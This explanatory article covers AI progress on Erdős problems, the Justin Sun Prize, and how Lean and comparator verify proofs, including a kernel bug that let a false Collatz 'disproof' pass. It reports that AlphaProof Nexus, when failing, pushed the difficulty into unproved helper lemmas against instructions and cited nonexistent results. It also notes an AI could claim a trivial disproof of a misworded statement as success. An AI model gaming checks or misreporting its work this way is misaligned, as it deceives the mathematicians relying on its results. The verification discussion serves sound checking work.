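On 25 November, the Office of Justin Sun published *Justin Sun Prize and MathDB Award First Prize for Lean Formalization* (2026), a press release about the Poincaré conjecture. It calls the award the "first confirmed award" from the collaboration with MathDB. The "first confirmed awards" of 5 October were the first for the prize as a whole, so the two descriptions are consistent.

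The Poincaré conjecture is the claim that every simply connected, closed 3-manifold is homeomorphic to the 3-sphere. Henri Poincaré posed it in 1904, and Grigori Perelman proved it in three papers he posted in 2002 and 2003. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, it was not a recent success for AI.

The idea is easier to picture one dimension lower, with surfaces. On the surface of a ball, you can shrink any loop of string to a point without lifting it off. On the surface of a doughnut you can't always do this, because a loop around the hole gets stuck. If every loop on a finite surface with no edge can shrink to a point, you can stretch or squash that surface into the surface of a ball. Poincaré asked whether the same is true one dimension up. A 3-manifold is a space that looks like ordinary three-dimensional space around every point, "closed" means finite and without an edge, and "simply connected"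 means that every loop shrinks to a point. The 3-sphere is the counterpart of the ball's surface. The conjecture is that every closed, simply connected 3-manifold can be stretched and bent into a 3-sphere.

Perelman's proof used the Ricci flow, a process Richard Hamilton had introduced for gradually evening out the curvature of a space. His three papers totaled fewer than 70 pages and left out many details. Several groups of mathematicians filled these in, including John Morgan and Gang Tian, whose book was more than 500 pages long.

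FrenzyMath published a complete Lean version of the proof on 28 September 2026, in *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026). The group mainly followed Morgan and Tian's book, and says that mathematicians and AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) did most of the work together within half a month. It presents formalization as a continuation of Morgan and Tian's work.

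FrenzyMath is an obvious candidate for the award, but its announcement came two months earlier, so it can't confirm that the group won. The group says that, to its knowledge, its version is the first to pass both Lean's ordinary check and a separate tool called Comparator. This doesn't rule out an earlier formalization by another team that had not passed both.

The case also shows why the prize separates its two shares, since a formalizer can earn 30% for a theorem that someone else proved more than twenty years ago. If the prize placed the Poincaré conjecture in its top tier and applied the usual division, the formalizer would get $300,000, and the solver's $700,000 would in principle go to Perelman. He is unlikely to want it, since he turned down the $1 million that Clay awarded him in 2010 for the same proof. Clay later used that money to support young mathematicians. 肖's summary of Sun's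 rules does not cover what happens to an unclaimed share.

### Has any money moved?

In principle, outsiders can check stablecoin payments more easily than bank transfers, because TRON and Ethereum are public records. Anyone with a transaction's identifier can look up the amount, the time, and the sending and receiving addresses.

However, an address doesn't identify its owner. A transfer of 300,000 USDT would show that a payment was made, but not that a mathematician received it for a proof. To verify an award, the prize would have to publish the transaction and the recipient would have to confirm that the address is theirs. Neither 肖 nor 中金在线 gives a transaction for any award, and both describe million-dollar rewards that nobody had yet claimed.

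The claim that recipients of the confirmed awards have passed the prize's checks comes from the prize's own announcements. These are some evidence that the procedure works, since a named recipient could publicly contradict a false announcement. They are weaker evidence of payment, because confirmation comes before the transfer, so it is uncertain how much Sun has paid, or to whom.

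## How much of the recent progress on Erdős problems is due to AI?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". GPT-5 had only located solutions that mathematicians had already published.

The search itself was useful. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been trying out ChatGPT for literature searches when he entered an Erdős problem and it gave him a reference. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from an academic position to work at OpenAI, then found lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Sellke accurately described the ten solved problems as "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Weil's post changed this to "previously unsolved". Bloom called the post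 "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". That is a little unfair, since the catalog still listed these problems as open.

The episode shows how much can hide behind the word "solved". An AI system can contribute to an Erdős problem in at least four ways:

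- It can find a proof that already exists, as GPT-5 did here.
- It can solve the problem with human guidance. For #858, a person went back and forth with several copies of a model.
- It can solve the problem alone, as with #1196, where one prompt was enough.
- It can formalize a proof that a person or another AI system has found.

Some cases are hard to classify. In January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve #728, a question about when certain numbers divide others, and Aristotle then confirmed the proof in Lean. Tao described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously", with that qualification because the model had received some feedback on a first attempt. Nobody found an earlier proof, though there were similar results by similar methods. Price usually asks one copy of a chatbot for a solution, gives the answer to a fresh copy to check, and repeats this until he gets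 something workable. He persists and decides when to stop, but contributes few mathematical ideas.

On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto posted an AI-generated proof for Problem 333, presenting it as the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human. The claim lasted only a few hours, because Erdős had already settled the problem in 1977. The model had written out a proof instead of citing one, but it may have learned the argument, or something close to it, from its training data. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model has done this.

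### What the counts include

The catalog had 576 resolved problems on 17 October 2026, 11 more than Quanta Magazine counted on 3 August. Neither total separates the problems that AI solved from those that people solved.

The best source is a public record of AI contributions that Tao started. When Scientific American consulted it, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025, mostly through literature search. That is about 17% of the 576, and it is a rough minimum for problems with any AI help because the number can only have grown since. The share that AI solved by itself must be smaller, but there seems to be no published count of it.

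One Google DeepMind project gives some idea of how many successes in the early months were new solutions. In January 2026, a team of 24 researchers reported using the company's model Gemini to go through 700 conjectures that the catalog listed as open. They solved four problems and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so about two thirds of the successes were already in the literature.

Hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models produced most of the new solutions in this period. This surprised Bloom, given how closely the AI companies were following his site.

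AI's share of the solutions may also be rising because people are leaving the problems to it. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying, because "there is no point anymore". Tao has stepped back from the Erdős problem community to get other work done. If fewer specialists work on these problems, AI will account for a larger share of the solutions even if the models don't improve.

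### What AlphaProof Nexus solved

A list of successes can't show how often AI succeeds, because people rarely announce their failures. To measure that, someone has to choose the problems first and report the results for all of them.

Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof Nexus, which combines a general language model with Lean, on every statement about an Erdős problem in its Formal Conjectures collection, 353 at the time. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system settled nine of them, or about 2.5%. *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题* (张, 2026) reports that the journal *Science* published the work in October, with a commentary declaring that the era of AI in research mathematics had arrived.

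The basic version of the system works as follows:

1. A user supplies a Lean file that contains the statement, with "sorry" in place of the proof. Markers show which parts of the file the system may change.
2. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro works on the problem in ordinary language and edits the file.
3. Lean checks the file after each round. If it finds an error, the message goes back to the model.
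4. If a "sorry" remains at the end of an attempt, the model adds a note about what it has learned, and the next attempt starts from there.

The full version has two additions. One is AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system trained to prove olympiad-level theorems in Lean. The language model can send it a small part of the argument, and AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message.

The other addition is a shared pool of unfinished proofs. Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, which doesn't show which of two incomplete attempts is closer to success. So a cheaper language model compares the attempts for plausibility, clarity and novelty and gives them chess-style ratings, which the system uses to choose which ones to continue. In the main run, the system stopped trying to prove a statement after 3,000 attempts.

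Problem #125, open since 1996, is a good example of what it solved. Let A be the set of numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, ...), and let B be the same for base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, ...). The question is whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N, however large N becomes.

Counting doesn't settle this. A has roughly N^0.63 members up to N and B has roughly N^0.5, which gives about N^1.13 pairs. That is more than enough to reach every number up to N, unless too many of the sums coincide.

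But the sums have gaps wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. For example, 3^5 = 243 and 4^4 = 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85. Sums that use only members up to these sizes are at most 206, and any other sum is at least 243, so all 36 numbers from 207 to 242 are missing.

Higher digits shift this pattern along the number line, so similar gaps recur further up. Powers of 3 and 4 also come close to each other repeatedly at larger scales, and each time the new gaps thin out what the earlier ones left. As this repeats, the share of numbers that are sums gets as close to zero as you like, so the answer is no.

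At one stage, the system had put nearly all of this difficulty into a single lemma, which AlphaProof couldn't prove. The language model then split it into smaller lemmas, including one about finding powers of 3 and 4 that are close together, and another about the gaps near them. AlphaProof proved all the smaller lemmas in under three minutes.

### How much the nine results are worth

Each success cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the computing spent on the other 344 statements. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding out which problems were tractable was itself a significant expense.

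Afterwards, they gave the nine solved statements to the basic version, which has only Gemini and Lean, and it solved all nine too. The full version was two to five times cheaper on #125 and #138 but cost about twice as much on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic version with smaller language models solved any. So most of the system's ability seems to have come from a strong general model that gets precise feedback from Lean. But the comparison can't show how many of the 353 the basic version would have settled, because it covers only statements the full version had already solved, and the basic version had 100 attempts at each.

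The collection often splits a problem into parts or adds variants, so fewer than nine problems were solved. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, traced the nine statements to seven problems in the catalog and considered four of them clearly resolved: #26, #125, #152 and #846. The catalog also marks #741 as solved, although one reading of it remained open. The system settled two of the three parts of #12 and only a variant of #138, so both problems stayed open.

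When the system failed, it often moved the whole difficulty into a helper lemma that restated the question in slightly different words, and left that lemma unproved, even when its instructions forbade this. In other cases it relied on "known results" that turned out not to exist. A reader could easily overlook either flaw in a long informal proof, but in Lean the unproved step stays marked "sorry" in the file.

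### The unit distance problem

Unlike these results, the unit distance problem, #90 in the catalog, mattered a good deal outside its own area of mathematics. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. With four points the most is five pairs, made by joining two equilateral triangles along a side. A square grid of 100 points has 180 such pairs, a little under 2n. Erdős knew of cleverer grids for which the number grows slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

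On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture, which most mathematicians had expected to be true. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an article on a technology company's blog, states the result as the existence of arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero. The model's construction used algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to this problem.

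Nine mathematicians wrote a companion paper that confirmed the proof and gave a simpler version. One of them, the Fields medalist Tim Gowers, wrote that if a human had written a paper with this result, he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close. People improved the result substantially within weeks. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, later used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about how many different sums and products a set of real numbers must have.

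According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model was general-purpose, and OpenAI had tested it on a collection of Erdős problems. The proof is strong evidence of what such a model can do at its best, but it doesn't show much about how often the model succeeds, because that depends on how it did on the rest of the collection.

On 1 August, OpenAI followed this with ten further results, including solutions to three more Erdős problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000. The model also formalized each argument in Lean and helped people prepare the manuscripts.

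### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They report solutions or progress on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI also released Lean formalizations of proofs, according to its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

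OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Lean would have rejected a proof with that error. This small fraction reflects only mistakes found within a day, and reading 722 research papers carefully takes far longer.

OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about how to share the results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reported that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

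The release covered much more than the Erdős catalog, so its results can't be added to the count of solved Erdős problems. But it has a published denominator, so a rough comparison is possible.

### A test on the hardest problems

Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom designed a stricter test. Bloom chose the problems he considered most difficult and interesting from the 652 then open. At a minimum, a human solution to each had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. The test states these problems as 68 conjectures in Lean. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human guidance.

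A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. Four other models, two older ones from OpenAI and two from Anthropic's Claude Fable series, resolved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra's total rose to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The 63 problems GPT-6 Astra did not resolve include the Erdős–Straus conjecture about 4/n.

| Run | Attempted | Outcome | Success rate |
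| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini, January 2026 | 700 conjectures listed as open | 4 new solutions, 9 old ones found | 0.6% for new solutions |
| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | 353 formal statements | 9 settled | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Bloom's selection | 68 conjectures | 2 resolved, or 5 with extra attempts | 3%, or 7% |
| OpenAI's October 2026 release | About 4,000 problems in many fields | Solutions or progress on 372 | At most 9% |

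These rates don't show a trend, because the problems differed in difficulty, the budgets differed, and the last row includes partial progress. Still, GPT-6 Astra's 3% is more impressive than AlphaProof Nexus's 2.5%, because Bloom had left the easy problems out of Astra's set.

One of GPT-6 Astra's five results settled problem #1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. He called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The goal is to find how small the largest member can be. The powers of two, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has it, and its largest member is 7 instead of 8.

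Erdős conjectured that the largest member must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. In the best sets previously known, it was about 22% of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fixed positive fraction, some set, possibly a very large one, has a largest member below that fraction of 2^n. Two of its four attempts produced a disproof, at costs of $405 and $1,384.

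### Why AI started with Erdős problems

A practical reason is that Bloom had already collected the problems. Lichtman told Quanta Magazine that AI companies realized the catalog "could effectively be a benchmark". Most of the statements are also short, so an amateur can paste one into a chatbot and a programmer can often write it in Lean without much preparation. This helps explain why people tried so many of them, but not why the models succeeded, since the Riemann hypothesis also has a short statement and has remained unsolved for 167 years.

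Another explanation is that few people had tried the problems. This fits the early record and accounts for many of the easy successes, but it can no longer account for AI's success in general. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure until the website drew attention to them, and needed only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. But they single out #90, #146 and #183 as famous problems with many papers and partial results behind them. Neglect explains the results of autumn 2026 even less well, because the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem were among the most heavily studied questions in mathematics.

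The subject matter may also have helped. Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas. Tsoukalas and colleagues note that Lean's library is well developed in such fields and that the work often breaks up into manageable pieces. Bloom told Physics World that AI seems to do much better at some types of mathematics than at others. But the Navier–Stokes equations belong to a very different area, differential equations, and OpenAI's ten results in August ranged from operator algebras to quantum complexity. Any firm limit that existed in the spring had weakened considerably by autumn.

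The best-supported explanation is that models are good at applying known techniques in new places. François Charton of the start-up AxiomMath told Physics World that language models have proved useful for finding similar problems and proofs in past literature. The unit distance proof used tools from a distant field, and the solution of #1196 combined two old tools. GPT-6 Astra's disproof of #74, a question about coloring infinite graphs, is elementary. The model found a disproof in all six of its attempts, once for only $47, so specialists had apparently missed an argument they could have found.

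Calling a technique "known" can make a solution sound easier than it was, since human mathematicians also build most proofs from existing ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts may need considerable time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one, even after Lean has verified the proof. The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case because its proof first appeared as Lean code, and mathematicians will have to work out its main ideas before they can say how many are new.

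## What does a computer-checked proof guarantee?

A successful check in Lean establishes that a statement, exactly as written in code, follows from Lean's axioms. This gives more certainty than a referee can offer for a long proof. People still have to check that the code expresses the problem Erdős meant.

### From code to verdict

Commands such as "norm_num" build a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's basic language. A small program called the kernel then checks this term. If a bug in "norm_num" produced a bad term, the kernel should reject it, so you don't need to trust the much larger body of code that searches for proofs.

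Here is a theorem with its proof term written out:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

It states that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The letter h stands for a proof of "P and Q". The term at the end pairs the second half of h, which proves Q, with the first half, which proves P, in that order. Lean treats every statement as a type, or kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type, so it checks a proof by checking that the types fit. If you write ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, Lean reports an error, because h.1 proves P where a proof of Q belongs.

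How much further checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. Lean's manual, in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as code written to deceive. It reserves the strictest check for high-risk cases, and its examples include high-reward proof competitions. The Justin Sun Prize is one of those, and many of its proofs come from AI. The strictest check uses a tool called comparator and goes as follows:

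1. Someone trustworthy writes a "challenge" file, which contains the theorem's statement with "sorry" in place of the proof.
2. The solver submits a "solution" file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, in case the code tries to do something harmful. It then exports the proof term as plain data.
4. It confirms that the two statements match, including all the definitions they depend on. A solver can't quietly change what "prime" means.
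5. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. One or more kernels check the exported proof.

Lean has three standard axioms. "propext" makes two statements equal if each implies the other. "Classical.choice" lets a proof pick an element from anything that isn't empty. "Quot.sound" makes objects equal once a definition groups them together, just as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.

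Lean lets anyone declare further axioms, so you could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The command "#print axioms" exposes this by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. It also exposes gaps, because Lean turns each "sorry" into an axiom called "sorryAx". In a long proof, the "sorry" may be in a distant lemma, and Lean's editor can show check marks next to a theorem even when a lemma it relies on is unfinished.

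### A false proof that Lean accepted

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no "sorry". The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

The disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that is never true. Since any statement follows from "False", the bug could have been used to "prove" anything. Lean's developers pushed a fix within about an hour of the report.

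A second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language, had also accepted the disproof. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first.

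De Moura replied that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel, and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before Lean's was reported. Kumar had used an older copy of nanoda. This is a reasonable defense of independent checking, but it only works for people who keep every checker up to date. An AI system that can search continuously for such bugs could still find one in each kernel at the same time.

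In October Lean began to ship with four additional kernels, as de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a formal proof that con-leche is consistent, meaning that it can't accept a proof of "False". The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent, so there is some circularity. Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. A fault in Lean's compiler that affected con-leche would be very unlikely to affect the Rust version.

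Even with all these kernels, the guarantee assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that the sandbox holds, and that no single bug affects every kernel. Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, also lists the operating system among the things users have to trust. The manual's list also includes human error in the challenge file, which is by far the most common problem in practice.

### When the wording is wrong

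Problem #123 starts with three whole numbers a, b and c, each at least 1, no two of which share a factor greater than 1. The available numbers are the products a^k·b^l·c^m, where the exponents may be zero. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of different available numbers, none of which divides another.

The simpler version with only 2 and 3 has a short solution, which Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 123* attributes to Jansen and others. If the number is even, halve it, find a sum for the half, and double every term. If it is odd, subtract the largest power of 3 that fits and find a sum for the remainder, which is even. For 19, subtracting 9 leaves 10. Half of 10 is 5, which is 3 + 2, so 10 = 6 + 4 and 19 = 9 + 6 + 4. None of these three numbers divides another.

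As worded, the claim is false when a, b and c are all 1. These values satisfy the conditions, since 1 has no factor greater than 1 to share. But every power of 1 is 1, so the only available term is 1. The terms have to be different, so you can use 1 only once, and no number above 1 is a sum of the required kind.

Excluding this one case wouldn't be enough, because the claim also fails for 2, 5 and 1. The available numbers in that case are products of 2s and 5s. In *On d-complete sequences of integers, II*, Chen and Yu (2023) cite a known result that with two numbers greater than 1, the claim holds only for 2 and 3. A solver therefore has to assume that all three numbers exceed 1, as Chen and Yu do in their own work on three numbers.

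In Lean, the fix is to replace "1 ≤ a" with "1 < a", and to do the same for b and c. Google DeepMind's version has this condition, as does the theorem that Colin Snyder posted with a proof by his AI system, Star Fleet. Snyder named the definition "IntendedStatement", so readers can see from the name that it departs from the literal wording.

Lean would accept a = b = c = 1 as a disproof of the literal statement of #123, though no mathematician would count it as a solution. An AI system that has to find either a proof or a disproof could report it as a success.

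### An easier problem than Erdős may have intended

The mistake in #123 is obvious once you try small numbers, but it took an AI-generated proof to reveal that one version of #124 was easy.

The problem starts with several different bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. If you subtract 1 from each base and add up the reciprocals of the results, the total must be at least 1. Here it is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The powers of all the bases, including a 1 for each base, form a list that begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. The question is whether every large enough number is a sum of entries from this list, with each entry used at most once.

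The answer is yes, and the proof is short. Brown's criterion, a known result, guarantees that you can reach every positive whole number if each entry is at most 1 more than the total of the entries before it. Let x be any entry. For each base d, the powers that come before x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, as the criterion requires, because the reciprocals of the numbers d − 1 add up to at least 1.

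If the list leaves out the 1s and perhaps other small powers, the totals fall short by a fixed amount and this argument fails. This harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Stefan Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li.

In late November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle the formal statement of the easier version, and it found a proof within hours. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat site, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that someone familiar with the problem first had to confirm the statement, and someone also had to check whether the literature already contained a solution.

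Bloom answered about two and a half hours later that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997. But he said the solution appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. He put the easier version at the level of a mathematical competition and said Erdős might have miswritten the problem. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Tao also thought that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and said nobody had noticed until Alexeev ran Aristotle.

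The formal statement had its own fault, an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so the proof settled a question Erdős had published. Whether he meant to ask that question is a historical matter that comparator can't check.

The original wording of Problem #728, which Barreto and Price solved with GPT-5.2 Pro, had a similar defect. The problem is to find numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a + b exceeds n by more than a multiple of log n. (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.) The original wording set no upper limit on a + b, so a and b could both equal n. The two products are then identical, which leaves nothing to prove. The corrected statement also requires a + b to be less than n plus a larger multiple of log n, which rules out this choice when n is large.

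Two different theorems can also share a name, even if each is stated faithfully in Lean. Another entry on Reservoir has a one-page disproof by Alpöge of the unit distance conjecture in its 1946 form, which said that n points have at most n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at unit distance, for some constant C. The proof depends only on the three standard axioms. But the entry notes that this result is weaker than a disproof with n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ > 0, since C/log log n shrinks toward zero as n grows. Saying that "the disproof of the unit distance conjecture" passed Lean therefore doesn't specify which of the two theorems was checked.

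### How often formal statements need correction

By late 2026 Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection contained 7,559 statements, 3,424 of them from Erdős problems. Contributors had fixed 291 that were unfaithful:

| Kind of error | Fixed | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong or missing conditions | 140 | The code leaves out a hypothesis that is in the source |
| Overlooked features of Lean | 103 | Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0 |
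| Unstated conventions | 23 | The source means "for all large enough N" without saying so |
| Errors in retelling | 15 | "At most" becomes "equal to" when someone restates a problem |
| Misread syntax | 9 | Parentheses in the wrong place |
| Mathematical errors in the source | 1 | The missing upper limit in #728 |

About 87% of these errors arose in the translation into Lean rather than in the source. They can be hard to spot. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it also required the coefficients beyond the highest power to be odd. Lean sets those to zero, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition.

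The 291 corrections come to just under 4% of the current total, but they include only the errors people found. An audit of 100 statements from the collection's first tagged release found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard to prove as the intended versions, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The weaker ones are the most dangerous for a prize, because a solver could win money for proving an easier theorem. An unprovable statement may also be false, and someone could then submit a disproof.

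The audited sample contained solved problems, textbook results and simple tests, but no open problems. The rate of wrong statements could be higher for open problems, because they have no known proof, and writing out a proof is one of the best ways to discover that a statement is wrong.

The maintainers therefore regularly run AlphaProof on the collection to try to prove and disprove its statements. Slides from a talk hosted by ICE-TCS, a computer science center in Iceland, give the rule of thumb that a formalization is probably wrong if the statement or its opposite is trivial to prove. People with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics also review each contribution. For the test on 68 Erdős conjectures, Epoch AI took 50 statements from the collection and generated the rest automatically, and Bloom reviewed the generated statements.

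It also helps if the statement is written before the proof. OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations uses the collection's statement with only technical changes, so OpenAI could not adjust the statement to suit its proof.

A more basic problem is that the Lean code released with a paper may not state the paper's main theorem. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released came with Lean code, though none of the three it withdrew did. In around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem, according to a passage by Buzzard that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon. One example is a paper with a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered these main theorems, but a reader could easily have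 assumed it did because OpenAI released the code with the papers.

### How the Lean community checked the Riemann hypothesis

On 12 November, Buzzard published a post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), with four questions to ask about any claim that a proof has been checked in Lean. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had answered all four questions, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

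1. Is the formal statement right? The Riemann hypothesis was already in mathlib, where specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It states that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. The formal version also excludes the point 1. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires a function to have some value everywhere.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
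3. Does it prove that statement? Volunteers put mathlib's statement in a separate file that used nothing from Alpöge's code. Two tools, comparator and a similar function in con-leche, confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly.
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug? Lean's official kernel, con-leche, its Rust version and several other checkers in different programming languages all accepted the exported proof.

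Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, describes one of these checks in detail in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He used Claude Code to run it on the university's servers. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that the theorems rely on and found no errors. Rubinstein published the scripts so that others could repeat the check.

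On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Comparator took five hours to confirm it with six kernels. Rubinstein had to run Comparator without the sandbox because Waterloo's servers don't allow it, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT got the same result with the sandbox on.

Two kernels, one of them out of date, accepted the Collatz "disproof". A similar trick would have worked here only if every checker had a flaw, including two with formal proofs of their own consistency. The checks all relied on mathlib's definitions and Lean's logic, so they weren't fully independent. But those definitions existed before the proof, and thousands of people use them. The remaining doubt is much smaller than for most published theorems.

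The check was also fast. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft, written by hand, in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). They had to look for mistakes in Masullo's draft and judge how serious they were, whereas readers could check Alpöge's proof by running a program.

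But the program doesn't explain the proof. Alpöge released no readable paper, and said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has been preparing a guide with the help of several AI models. Its 265-page second draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered hypotheses and does not yet fully prove any of them, although the Lean code does contain a complete proof.

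### Novelty, importance and credit

Lean's check does not show whether a theorem is new. Google DeepMind set aside 100 open statements as a fixed test, and 17 have since been marked "solved". Three of those 17 had already been settled in the literature. Bloom suspected that #124 might also have appeared in some competition, and therefore in Aristotle's training data.

The kernel also doesn't measure a result's importance. It would accept a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis just as it accepts one of #124. When a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, Lean doesn't check whether the answer is informative. If the question is which numbers have a certain property, a solver could answer "the numbers with that property", and the proof would be valid. Google DeepMind explicitly leaves it to others to judge whether such an answer is mathematically meaningful.

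A proof term also doesn't record who had the idea, who wrote the prompt or who came first. Sernau's group rewrote the proof by Alpöge and Claude, and the theorems in the two versions are word for word the same. Comparator would have given the same result if the group had found a completely different proof on its own. To divide a reward between the two teams, a committee would have to look at the dates, the history of the code and what the people involved say about their work.

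## Does the prize serve mathematics or its founder?

The prize clearly brings Sun publicity. It could also help mathematics, mainly by paying people to formalize proofs, but there is little sign yet that it has led anyone to prove something new. The 66 results named in September already had complete Lean proofs, and Price proved #1196 in April, five months before the prize began. The prize can't have encouraged that work, though it may have rewarded it.

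Money can still affect what mathematicians work on next. In 1974 Erdős paid Szemerédi $1,000 for solving a problem. Graham told Nautilus that Szemerédi had taken it up for the money, saying he "could certainly use" it. The Justin Sun Prize is less than three months old, so it is too early to look for a similar case.

### Sun's case

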